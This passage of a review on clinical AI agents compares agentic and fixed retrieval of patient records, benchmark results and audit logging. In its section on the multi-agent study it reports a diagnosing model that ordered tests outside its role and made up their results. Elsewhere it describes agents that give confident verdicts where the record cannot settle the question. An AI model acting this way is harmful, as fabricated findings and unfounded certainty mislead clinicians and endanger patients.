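The one-request design isn't a good stand-in for a fixed pipeline, though. It could fetch only one type of record, so it couldn't answer a question about whether a patient had a certain ultrasound procedure during her first hospital visit, which requires both the list of visits and the list of procedures. A fixed pipeline could fetch both every time. The comparison therefore favours the agent on any question that needs two types of record, although most questions needed very few records.

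### Keeping hold of what the agent has read

An agent that reads records over many steps must also keep track of its earlier results. In *AGENTEHR*, Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on harder tasks, in which an agent predicts a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, procedures or transfers from the hospital records so far. The agent has 19 tools, including keyword search and direct database queries. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of correct items it listed with the share of its listed items that were correct.

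Liao and colleagues' main comparison includes only agents, so it can't show whether agents beat fixed pipelines. It does show that scores depend on how records are handled after retrieval. With Grok 4.1 Fast, a standard ReAct agent scored 0.2501, while ReSum, which replaces earlier results with a running summary, scored 0.2237. Liao and colleagues argue that the summary may drop a result that looks irrelevant before a later one gives it meaning.

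Xiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On questions about earlier visits, their rolling summary scored 51.7%, 4.8 points lower than the full history. But summaries can also help: ReSum raised the score of a weaker model, Qwen3-Next-80B, from 0.1800 to 0.1994.

Liao and colleagues' method, RetroSum, keeps the full record of the agent's requests and results and adds a summary. The model periodically rereads that record and revises the summary. This raised Grok's score to 0.2609, and to 0.2880 when the agent could also consult lessons from training cases.

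The largest reported gain, 29.16%, is a relative increase from 0.1639 to 0.2117 for one of the smaller models, with the training lessons included. Even the best average in that comparison is low. The reference answers are what doctors recorded, so some of the agent's predictions that were marked wrong may have been reasonable.

### MIRA's results against doctors

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports the most prominent result for a medical agent. The agent, MIRA, works through emergency cases in a simulated record system. It questions a simulated patient, requests examination findings, blood tests and scans, then gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The cases come from past admissions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. If MIRA requests a test that the hospital never ran, the software returns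 "N/A".

MIRA gave the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases. On 311 of those cases, Ferber and colleagues also asked doctors to use the same system. MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, and a group of six doctors with mixed experience scored 71.1%.

MIRA's results are good evidence that an agent can gather its own findings and make a diagnosis from them. They don't show that choosing the findings made MIRA more accurate, because the doctors it was compared with also chose theirs. As with RadOnc-GPT, nobody tested the same model on a fixed set of records, and a pipeline that gave the model every result on file might have done as well or better. MIRA also requested 51.1% of the blood tests on file, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified doctors, so some of its lead may have come from having more information.

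Most of the cases also involved little reading of old charts, because MIRA could open documents from earlier visits only for patients with pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues report that this was the one disease on which MIRA merely matched the board-certified doctors. The comparison included only 21 such cases, too few to tell whether the older documents made a difference.

The journal also published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. The early reports use the system's original name, AIDOC. Ferber and colleagues renamed it MIRA after a referee pointed out that a radiology company was already using the name AIDOC.

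That referee called the agent, the simulated patient and the evaluation a "black box" because the code was missing. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had submitted all the code with the manuscript but that it had not reached the referees. They sent it again and promised to publish it under an open-source licence. A reviewer who later examined the code reported no obvious mistake. The dispute over transparency was about whether other researchers could check the study, not whether a doctor could find out why MIRA had requested a particular test.

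Another referee objected that an agent that becomes more accurate by ordering more tests may simply be expensive. Ferber and colleagues answered that the extra tests were blood tests, which do little harm, and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors. The referees also suggested that the MIMIC-IV cases may have been in the training data of GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that this could have inflated the scores.

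### When is a fixed rule good enough?

How many extra tokens an agent uses for each additional correct answer depends on the method it replaces. In Xiang and colleagues' test, switching from static retrieval to the agent gave about 5 more correct answers per 100 questions and used about 3.1 million more tokens, or roughly 600,000 for each extra correct answer. Switching from the full history to the agent used only about 105,000 more tokens for each extra correct answer. A hospital that already sends whole charts to a model could therefore gain accuracy with fairly little extra reading, while one that uses static retrieval would have to decide whether five more correct answers per 100 questions justify eight times as much reading.

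A fixed rule is probably as good as an agent when every patient's answer is in the same few places and the record system labels those places reliably. A program can fetch a patient's date of birth or latest potassium result without a model. The case for an agent is weak when the question needs one recent item. On Xiang and colleagues' one-item questions, the agent scored 3.2 points higher than static retrieval with the recency bonus, but there were about 400 such questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

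Runtime retrieval is more likely to help when the chart is too large to send in full, or when one record determines which other record matters. For example, a scan report may mention a biopsy, or a high reading may make an old one important. In either case, the agent needs tools that can filter what it retrieves and a clear instruction about what to do when it finds nothing where it expected a record.

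Developers could combine fixed retrieval with the agent's own choices. A fixed rule could fetch the records that doctors always want for a given question, and the agent could then read them and request anything missing. This might avoid many of the agent's early mistakes and reserve most of the tokens for patients who need a longer search. None of these studies compared this design with a good fixed pipeline using the same model and charts.

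## Can an agent reach the right answer after an inadequate search?

An agent can give the right answer without reading the records that justify it. For the prostate patient, it might find "no evidence of recurrence" in a two-year-old clinic note, answer that the cancer has not come back, and never open this year's PSA results. If the cancer hasn't come back, the answer is correct. The same search would give the wrong answer for a patient whose PSA had risen since that note.

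### Two measures of a search

Evidence coverage is the share of the needed records that the agent read. Reading precision is the share of the records it read that it needed:

- evidence coverage = needed records read ÷ records needed
- reading precision = needed records read ÷ all records read

Suppose a question requires 10 records, and the agent reads 40, including 9 of those 10. Its coverage is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, and its precision is 9 ÷ 40, or 22.5%. Lee and colleagues reported retrieval figures of this kind for o4-mini.

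Low precision means the agent exposed private information it didn't need, and the extra material can make the answer worse. Low coverage is usually more dangerous to the patient, but even a high percentage can mislead. An agent that reads nine of the ten required records has 90% coverage, but its search is still poor if the tenth is the biopsy report. Someone also has to determine which records a question requires, for instance by having clinicians check the chart for essential records the agent didn't read.

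The accuracy of the final answers doesn't measure how well an agent searched. If 70% of the patients in a test had no recurrence, an agent that opened no records and always answered "no" would score 70%. An agent can also find the right record and still give the wrong answer. In the *PhysicianBench* case, the agent retrieved the patient's diagnosis code and then diagnosed a different form of the disease.

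### How CliniCARE-Bench checks the search

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' searches separately from their answers. Each of its 25 scenarios is a question that a hospital might ask when auditing past care, such as whether a discharge medication list left out a drug that the patient had been taking at home. Applying each scenario to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV gave 750 cases.

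The agents used tools that fetched one patient's records by type, such as notes or laboratory results. They could also run limited database queries, do calculations and search a shared collection of clinical guidelines. Software logged every call. Each agent then gave one of four verdicts:

- Yes
- No
- Indeterminate: Lack of Data, when the necessary evidence is missing
- Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous, when the evidence is there but doesn't support a single interpretation

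In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The main evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. A result counts as injury if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. One such result is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires at least two results in the 48 hours, all below both thresholds, because a single normal result could miss the peak. If the only result is normal, the correct verdict is "lack of data". For a patient on long-term dialysis, the correct verdict is "medically ambiguous" because the thresholds don't apply.

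Suppose the baseline is 1.0 mg/dL and the results after the scan are 1.1 and then 1.2. The correct answer is "no". An agent that read only the 1.1 and answered "no" would be right, but it would have given the same answer if the second result had been 1.4, which counts as injury.

### Required steps and prohibited shortcuts

Clinicians wrote a rubric for each scenario, with four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited shortcuts. A required step might be to confirm that doctors had actually tested for the main possible causes of a problem. The prohibited shortcuts include:

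- concluding that something happened from an administrative code alone
- treating the time when a doctor ordered a procedure as the time when it took place
- claiming that one event caused another when the record doesn't support it

Each item is worth one or two points. A language model, GPT-5.5, compared the agent's report and its logged tool calls with the rubric. The process score is the points for steps taken minus the points for shortcuts used, divided by the total available for steps, with a minimum of zero. An agent that earns 7 of 10 available points but uses one two-point shortcut scores (7 − 2) ÷ 10, or 50%.

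Chatrath and colleagues also report what they call defect-free accuracy, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent used no prohibited shortcut. They tested 16 systems, each a model combined with the software that runs its loop. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower. Five of the systems illustrate the range:

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Process score |
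|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 75.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 69.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop from accuracy to defect-free accuracy. About one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut, and its rank fell from seventh to twelfth. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from twelfth to seventh, and the top two models kept their positions.

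Rerunning an agent and checking whether its answers match would miss many errors. The researchers ran each of five systems three times on 148 of the cases, and the systems gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% to 20.9% of those cases.

### A patient whose infection nobody tested for

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis (a scarred liver) was admitted with hepatic encephalopathy, the confusion that liver failure can cause. The agents had to determine whether the record confirmed or ruled out the usual triggers, such as infection, bleeding or missed medication. The patient also had a moderate amount of fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected. Doctors check for this by drawing some of the fluid off with a needle and testing it. The record had no such test during the admission, so the reference verdict was lack of data.

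Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway. Twelve answered "yes" and one "no", with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them used the same prohibited shortcut, claiming that the patient did not have the infection although nobody had tested the fluid. No system got credit for confirming that doctors had properly investigated the main possible triggers.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system credited with flagging that a likely trigger had not been tested. It used no prohibited shortcut, but it disregarded this gap in the record when it answered "no" with 88% confidence.

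DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the correct verdict, but none of them got credit for any required step. They also used no prohibited shortcuts, so all three verdicts count towards defect-free accuracy. Defect-free accuracy can therefore include correct verdicts that were not based on a sound investigation. The process score does reflect this problem, since each of the three would score zero.

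### Answering when the record can't settle the question

The published rates imply that the reference verdict was indeterminate in about 150 of the 750 cases, meaning the record couldn't settle them. The systems still gave a definite yes or no in 21.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.3% (MiniMax M3) of those cases. They abstained in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the other 600 or so. All 16 systems had a higher error rate on the indeterminate cases, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems abstain too rarely.

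That conclusion needs qualifying, because four times as many cases had a definite answer as an indeterminate one. Claude Opus 5's rates work out to 48 definite answers that should have been indeterminate and 63 indeterminate answers that should have been definite. It gave 165 indeterminate verdicts in all, more than the correct total of 150, so its problem was abstaining on the wrong cases rather than too rarely.

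A verdict of "lack of data" isn't reliable either. Across the systems, only 46% to 67% of those verdicts were correct. If a hospital sent such cases to a doctor, the doctor would find some charts that lacked the data, but also many that contained the answer.

### How much of the required evidence the agents found

For each scenario, Chatrath and colleagues listed three to nine database tables that an agent should consult and four to eleven findings that its report should address. They then measured three things:

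| System | Required tables consulted | Required findings reported | Claims supported by the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 76.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 60.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.1% | 73.7% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 90.0% | 76.7% | 94.0% |

Kimi K2.7 Code consulted the largest share of required tables of any system and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest (68.9% on average), yet Gemini was 6.2 points more accurate, with 72.7% of its verdicts correct. Table coverage and accuracy are reported as separate averages, so the share of correct verdicts that followed an incomplete search is unknown. Some of Gemini's correct verdicts must have followed one, however. Even if every search behind its wrong verdicts had missed all the required tables, the searches behind its correct verdicts would have covered at most about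 95% of them on average (68.9 ÷ 72.7). The searches behind wrong verdicts presumably found some required tables, so the real average for correct verdicts was probably much lower.

Consulting a table is a looser standard than reading each needed record. An agent gets credit for a table once it sends a query with the right patient and dates, even if the query returns nothing. That is sensible when an empty result is itself the evidence, but an agent can query the notes table and still miss the note it needs. The researchers didn't measure reading precision, so opening the entire chart wouldn't lower an agent's scores.

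The citation scores are high by comparison. For each system, at least 98.5% of the record identifiers it cited came from records it had retrieved, and the cited evidence supported between 86.9% and 97.1% of its clinical claims. Most of the unsupported claims went beyond the evidence rather than contradicting it. These scores cover only what a report includes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best-supported claims, at 97.1%, but reported only 76.8% of the required findings. A reviewer who checked each of its citations would find few errors but could still miss the findings it left out.

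### How far can the benchmark be trusted?

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the reference verdicts. Each examined every case with the full scoring criteria, which the tested agents did not have. All three models agreed on 556 cases, and two agreed on another 183. Clinicians settled the remaining 11.

Clinicians then checked a sample of 75 cases. A majority of the models had agreed on 70 of these, and the clinician reached the same verdict on 64, including all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If that rate held for all 183 split cases, a clinician would dispute about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the test, which is more than the 3.4-point gap between first place and seventh. Some dispute is unavoidable, because two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed with each other on only 80% of them.

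These clinicians read the three models' reports, not the charts, which is a more serious problem for judging searches. If all three models had missed the same record, the clinician would probably have missed it too. GPT-5.5 also helped to set the reference verdicts and graded the searches, and it came first. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no sign that judges favoured their own family of models when grading guideline citations, but GPT-5.5 alone graded the reported findings and the support for claims.

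The rubrics reflect one view of good procedure. Two clinicians reviewed every scenario, and some rules come from published guidelines, but others are choices made for this benchmark. An experienced doctor might reasonably skip a required step for a particular patient. When five models graded the same runs, they disagreed on 16% of rubric items. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how often a human auditor would use the same shortcuts.

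The grading method may also have penalized agents with long traces. Software split the longest traces into parts, and a shortcut counted if the judge found it in any part, so longer traces had more chances of a false alarm. The three Gemini systems took the most turns. Two of them lost the most points for shortcuts, and the third lost the sixth most. It is unclear how much of this comes from the grading.

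All but one of the 19 authors list Scale AI as an affiliation. The company sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary accuracy scores are not enough. The finding may still be right, but other researchers need to check it, and the authors had not released the scenarios and code when they published the results.

### Does finding more information lead to better decisions?

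In *ClinEnv*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between how adequately a model searched and how accurate its answers were. They divided 3,509 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV into stages. At each stage, the model starts with no clinical information and questions up to four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the patient's earlier discharge summaries. It then chooses drugs, procedures or diagnoses, and software compares its choices with what the hospital recorded.

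Coverage is the percentage of the sources' key facts that the model obtained. GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models, with coverage of 43.0% and an F1 score of 0.306 for its decisions. Across stages, the correlation between coverage and decision score was only 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Running more queries didn't help much either. GPT-5.4 went from about four queries per stage early in an admission to more than fifty in late stages, but its coverage stayed near 45%. Lu and colleagues also report an efficiency score, which divides coverage by the average number of queries per source when that average exceeds one. With four sources and 45% coverage, four queries give a score of 0.45 and fifty give 0.036 (0.45 ÷ 12.5).

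They conclude that the models are limited mainly by clinical reasoning, not access to information. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their coverage measure includes every key fact a source holds, whether or not the decision depends on it. A model that obtained the one decisive laboratory result and little else could score high on the decision despite low coverage. GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's, so its overall coverage could be fairly high even though important test results were missing. The environment can also give a model all the information at once. A comparison with that mode would test the conclusion directly, but the main results cover only models that had to ask for information.

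### Missing tests in older and newer models

In an earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) looked at specific missing tests. They created MIMIC-CDM, a set of records from 2,400 emergency patients whose abdominal pain had one of four causes: appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder, or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall. The model received the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis. Data rules at the time prohibited sending these records to outside companies, so the researchers used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, and two models derived from it.

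| Model | Gathered its own findings | Received all the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.5% | 58.8% |
| OASST | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| WizardLM | 53.9% | 65.1% |

All three models were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to gather the findings themselves. They often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan, and WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, a standard test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with the disease. It correctly diagnosed 44.1% of pancreatitis patients, and Hager and colleagues attribute part of this low score to the missing tests.

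The models in MIMIC-CDM received selected findings relevant to the diagnosis, rather than months of mostly irrelevant records. The result therefore does not necessarily conflict with Xiang and colleagues' finding that agents did better than models that read the full history. It is closer to their comparison between an agent and a model given only the relevant facts, in which the agent also scored lower.

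Newer models did better on the same patients. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which gathered their own findings and diagnosed 61.6% to 78.0% of patients correctly. The set-up was different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers didn't test the models with all the findings supplied, so it is also unknown whether newer models still lose accuracy by gathering their own. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) also used these cases, and removed the diagnosis fields from the agent's input so that it could not copy the answer.

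Bedi and colleagues also divided the work among three models, one to gather findings, one to interpret laboratory results and one to make the diagnosis. The system that combined the best performer at each task diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other three-model systems and 75.6% for the best single model. It beat only two of the 25 other three-model systems.

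The way the researchers chose the model to gather findings probably contributed. For each model, they divided the share of guideline-recommended test categories it covered by the average number of tests it requested, then picked the model with the highest ratio among those with coverage above 50%. GPT-4o had the highest ratio, 0.107, with 64% coverage and about six tests per patient. A model that covered 55% with four tests would have scored higher, at 0.138. The ratio favors models that stop early, and it had no significant correlation with diagnostic accuracy across all the systems.

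In 84 of the 1,190 test cases, GPT-4o stopped gathering findings before it had essential ones, especially scans for patients with pancreatitis. The diagnosing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was not supposed to order tests, but in 165 cases it tried to and made up the results. The best three-model system reversed these roles, using Gemini to gather and interpret the findings and GPT-4o to make the diagnosis, and it invented results in only five cases. A hospital that changes the model searching its records would need to retest the whole system, including what the answering model does when a result it needs is missing.

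## What must be recorded to reconstruct which data were consulted?

When an agent gives a wrong answer, a reviewer first has to find out whether the model received the record that would have corrected it. One log is rarely enough to show this. The hospital's record system produces the access log, the agent's software produces the trace, and the model generates its own reasons and citations, so a hospital can easily have some of these without the others.

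| Layer of evidence | What a reviewer can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Which account opened the patient's chart, and when | What the model received |
| Trace | What the agent requested, and in what order | What the records contained, if the trace holds only a count or a pointer for each result |
| Copy of each result as returned | What each record contained at that moment | Whether all of it reached the model |
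| Exact text of the model's input at each step | What the model had available when it chose a request or answered | Which parts of that text influenced it |
| Model, prompt and software versions | Which set-up produced the answer, and which other patients had the same one | What happened in this patient's case |
| Rationale | What reason the model gave | Whether that was the real reason |
| Citations in the answer | Which records the answer relies on | Which other records the agent opened, and which it never opened |

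### An invented case with six tool calls

The following patient is invented. He finished radiotherapy for prostate cancer in March 2020. On 14 May 2026, his doctor asks an agent whether the cancer has come back, and the agent makes six tool calls:

| Call | Request | Result | Cited in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment summary | One document, with the date when radiotherapy ended | No |
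| 2 | PSA results since March 2020 | Nine results, the lowest 0.3 ng/mL and the latest 1.1 (June 2025) | Only the latest |
| 3 | Urology notes since January 2025 | Six notes | No |
| 4 | Radiology reports since January 2025 | Nothing found | No |
| 5 | Pathology reports since March 2020 | One report, on a harmless mole | No |
| 6 | Latest radiation oncology letter | One letter from June 2025, which mentions "no evidence of recurrence" | Yes |

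The agent wrongly answers that there is no sign of recurrence. At the end of a urology note from February 2026, a doctor wrote that another clinic had measured the patient's PSA at 2.8. That is 2.5 above his lowest value, enough to count as a sign of recurrence under the rule Holmes and colleagues used. The chart also contains a scanned letter from the other clinic, which the agent never opened.

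A privacy officer who has only the access log can reconstruct no more than it records, and logs vary in detail. The patent *System for explanation-based auditing of medical records data* describes the log of CareWeb, a record system at the University of Michigan, as having four main fields: the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing laboratory reports. The log at an Oregon hospital was more detailed, and *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* used it to identify the individual notes that clinicians had opened around each visit.

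From either kind of log, the officer could tell that the doctor's account opened this patient's chart several times within a minute. He could then check whether the patient was under her care. That may be all he needs to deal with a privacy complaint.

A clinician investigating the missed recurrence would still lack most of what she needs. Even if the log listed the February note, she couldn't tell from it whether the note's last paragraph reached the model. The trace would show that the agent searched for urology notes and got six, and a copy of the results would show the February note with the 2.8 at the end. At this point she would probably conclude that the model had overlooked the value.

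But suppose the agent's software cuts every note to its first 1,000 words before passing it to the model, much as RadOnc-GPT prunes long conversations, and the PSA value was in the part it removed. To discover this, the clinician needs the exact text the model received. A better model would have made the same mistake, so the remedy is different too.

The hospital would then want to find other patients with the same problem. If it saved the software, prompt and model versions with every run, it could list everyone whose notes went through the same versions.

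The model may also have generated a rationale, such as "the oncology letter will confirm whether there has been a recurrence", but this is not independent evidence of why it selected the letter.

The six calls returned 18 records, but the answer cites only two. Both citations are accurate, so a doctor who checked them would find nothing wrong. The other 16 records include the report on the mole, which the agent was right to set aside, and the February note, which should have changed the answer. A list of citations omits both. It also omits the radiology search that returned nothing, although a doctor would want to know that "no sign of recurrence" was not based on a recent scan.

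None of these layers lists the records the agent never opened. To find the scanned letter, the clinician has to compare the trace with an index of the chart as it stood on 14 May. The agent's software could save such an index, which would take little storage because it needs only the date, type and author of each record.

### What the access-log standards cover

HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard, has a common format for log entries called AuditEvent. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, in its 2026 draft for the next version of FHIR, an entry records who was involved in an event, which data they used, and where, when and why. The format uses "agent" for anyone or anything involved, including a doctor, a hospital or a piece of software, and one entry can list several agents.

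The organization Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) specifies how health systems should apply such standards. Its audit-trail profile, ATNA, covers how systems send log entries to a central store and retrieve them. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* adds templates for what the entries should contain. The software that requests a record and the server that supplies it each write an entry, which makes failures easier to detect. If the request carries an ID number, IHE recommends that both entries include it so that an investigator can match them. Hospitals can use existing components for this, such as HAPI FHIR's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP) Interceptor*, which generates these entries automatically on a FHIR server.

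For reviewing agents, the main gap in these standards is how they treat searches. HL7 advises that an entry for a search should include the request but not the contents of the response, because those contents are sensitive, already in the system and "discoverable by replaying the search request". IHE gives similar advice for its minimal template, and adds that anyone who repeats the search must adjust the results for the time of the original search.

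In the invented case, calls 2 to 5 were searches. The log would contain the exact request for urology notes since January 2025, but not necessarily a list of the six notes. But a hospital can log which records a search returned without copying their contents. In a worked example from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform, the log entry for a search includes a reference to the record returned. For the invented patient, references like this would show whether the February note was among the results.

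### Recording how an answer came about

An access log lists events, whereas provenance describes where a piece of data came from. The usual model for provenance is W3C PROV, a web standard with three basic elements: entities (data), activities (the processes that use or produce data) and agents (the people or software responsible). FHIR has its own version, a resource called Provenance.

HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* adapts Provenance to data that an AI system created or changed. Every resource containing such data must carry a label indicating that AI was involved. A Provenance resource is optional, so the guide warns that its absence doesn't mean AI was uninvolved. When included, it can name the model, the prompt, the records supplied to the model and any person who checked the output.

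Both the label and the Provenance resource describe data in the chart. If the doctor reads the agent's answer on a screen and saves nothing, there is no new resource to describe. If she saves the answer as a note, the Provenance resource could list all 18 records as inputs, including the 16 that the answer doesn't cite, but it might not show that the software had cut one of the records short.

Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports on an August meeting of people working on the guide, who were still resolving comments on the draft. The guide is partly meant to help hospitals find affected data after someone discovers a fault in a model or prompt, as in the invented case. The draft didn't yet cover chains of AI systems, in which one system's output becomes another's input. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, argued that filling in a questionnaire from a phone call would need three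 Provenance resources, one each for transcribing the call, extracting the facts and filling in the form.

A developer at the same meeting, Malte Sussdorff, had already built this for two German practices with about ten doctors. His system saves the transcript of a dictation as a separate resource, with its own Provenance, before another model extracts data from it. He said adding the guide to his software took about a day. This is encouraging, but it's one developer's account of a small deployment.

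Recording an agent's individual steps requires a more detailed model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV with elements for the AI agent, each tool execution, each model call, and that call's prompt and response. It also records the model's name, provider and settings. The links between these elements form a graph that can be followed in either direction. In the invented patient's case, an investigator could start from the wrong answer and work back to the model call that produced it, the shortened note in its input, and the search that returned the note. She could also start from a faulty record and find every later answer that used it.

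Souza and colleagues demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing, in which GPT-4o chooses the control settings for each layer. They used no clinical data, and they didn't measure whether the graph helps people find errors faster or how often it misses a step. The graph also can't show which input mattered. One example query retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision", but the result includes the model's written response, so a reviewer still relies on the model's own account.

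### Whose account did the agent use?

An agent needs an account to open records, and the choice of account affects what the log means. One option is the clinician's account. Fire Arrow's *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data*, a vendor's documentation, recommends that the agent pass the clinician's login token (data that proves who has logged in) to the record system. The agent can then read only what that clinician is allowed to read. Evoleen's *AI agents on FHIR* lists as an advantage that the log shows these reads under the clinician's name rather than a generic AI account.

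This does keep a person accountable for the agent's reading. But if the log lists only the doctor, it will look as if she opened records she may never have seen. In the invented case, she might have read only the answer and the two records it cites. If the patient later sued, the log would appear to show that the doctor had opened the February note with the high PSA value.

If fifty doctors use an agent through one shared account, the log shows that software opened the chart, but it doesn't by itself show which doctor asked about the patient.

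The standards already allow a log entry to name both the user and the software that made the request, and IHE's templates have a separate field for each. The software that writes the log can copy both identities from the login token if it can read the token. If the token is encrypted, the log can keep up to 32 characters from its end, which is enough to link entries from the same login. But a doctor may ask the agent about several patients during one login, so a separate number for each run would make that run's calls easier to group.

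Entries can also state a purpose of use, a code for why someone is accessing the data. In *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025), John Moehrke, co-chair of HL7's security group, describes three codes for AI: TREATDS for treatment decisions, PMTDS for payment decisions, and MLTRAINING for training a model. A hospital could use them to enforce a patient's consent, for example by letting an agent read the chart for treatment but not for training. HL7 allows one purpose for the whole event and another for each participant, and lets the system omit the purpose when it is unknown.

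These codes are too broad to explain individual choices. The agent would presumably put TREATDS on all six requests, including the one that returned the report on the mole. In *Expressing CareRelation in AuditEvent* (2021), an online discussion among software developers, one developer described a record system that logs one of about 15 reasons, such as "patient visiting own unit", whenever a clinician opens a new patient's record. These reasons are more informative, but each still applies to the whole chart.

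### Inferring why someone opened a chart

Most logs don't include a reason for each access, so researchers have tried to work it out afterwards. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observed in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that the reason for most accesses can be inferred from other data in the same database. If Dr Lee opened a patient's chart and the patient had an appointment with Dr Lee, the appointment is a likely reason. A referral could similarly link a specialist to a patient. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote general forms of such links, called explanation templates, and software searched for matches.

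Fabbri and LeFevre used a log and other data from the University of Michigan Health System to explain over 94% of accesses. Their follow-up, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), added patients' diagnoses to help identify the clinical or operational reason for an access. The system filters out the accesses it can explain, so compliance staff have fewer to check by hand. Fabbri later developed the approach commercially, and a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) includes the sales claim that the product filters out 95–99% of accesses.

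Explaining 94% of accesses still leaves 60,000 unexplained in a log of a million. An explained access can also be improper. A doctor who has an appointment with a patient could open a psychiatric note out of curiosity, and the appointment would still explain the access. Broader templates explain more accesses, including more of these improper ones.

The method should also work fairly well for explaining why an agent opened a chart, as long as the log names the person the agent was working for. The Mayo Clinic system that summarises each day's patients is an easy case, because every chart it opens belongs to someone on the appointment list. An agent with its own account has no appointments or referrals, so the software would need a template that links the agent to a clinician's request and the clinician to the patient.

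Older rules for catching misuse also depend on knowing who requested the record. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) describes rules that flag an employee's access to the records of a family member or co-worker. If an employee asks an agent about a cousin's blood test and the log names only the agent, such a rule will miss it.

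Explaining why the agent opened one record and not another is much harder. The appointment explains why the agent opened the chart, but it applies equally to all six calls and so can't explain the choice of each record. A developer could write templates that link records to each other, such as "the agent opened this pathology report after reading a scan report that recommended a biopsy". These templates would have the advantage of not depending on the model's own account, but they would produce a plausible reason whether or not it was the actual one. Fabbri and LeFevre studied accesses by hospital staff, so their results don't show how well this would work for an agent.

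### What the law requires

US law focuses on accountability for access. The HIPAA Security Rule, the federal regulation on electronic health data, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing such data. Hospitals must also review those records regularly and give each user a unique name or number, which is another argument against shared accounts.

The rule doesn't specify the fields of a log. The survey *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* gives examples of what an IHE audit trail can establish, such as whose records a user opened or which users opened a patient's record. An access log is enough to establish these facts. The rule also covers the activity of the agent's software, because that software holds patient data, but it doesn't expressly require a copy of the model's input at each step.

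The EU AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't specify whether a medical agent must log every record it reads.

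These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which can include medical devices. Whether an agent that reads charts is high-risk therefore depends on what the hospital uses it for.

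Once the duties apply, developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months may be too short for investigating a missed cancer, which can take years to be discovered.

### A trace is also patient data

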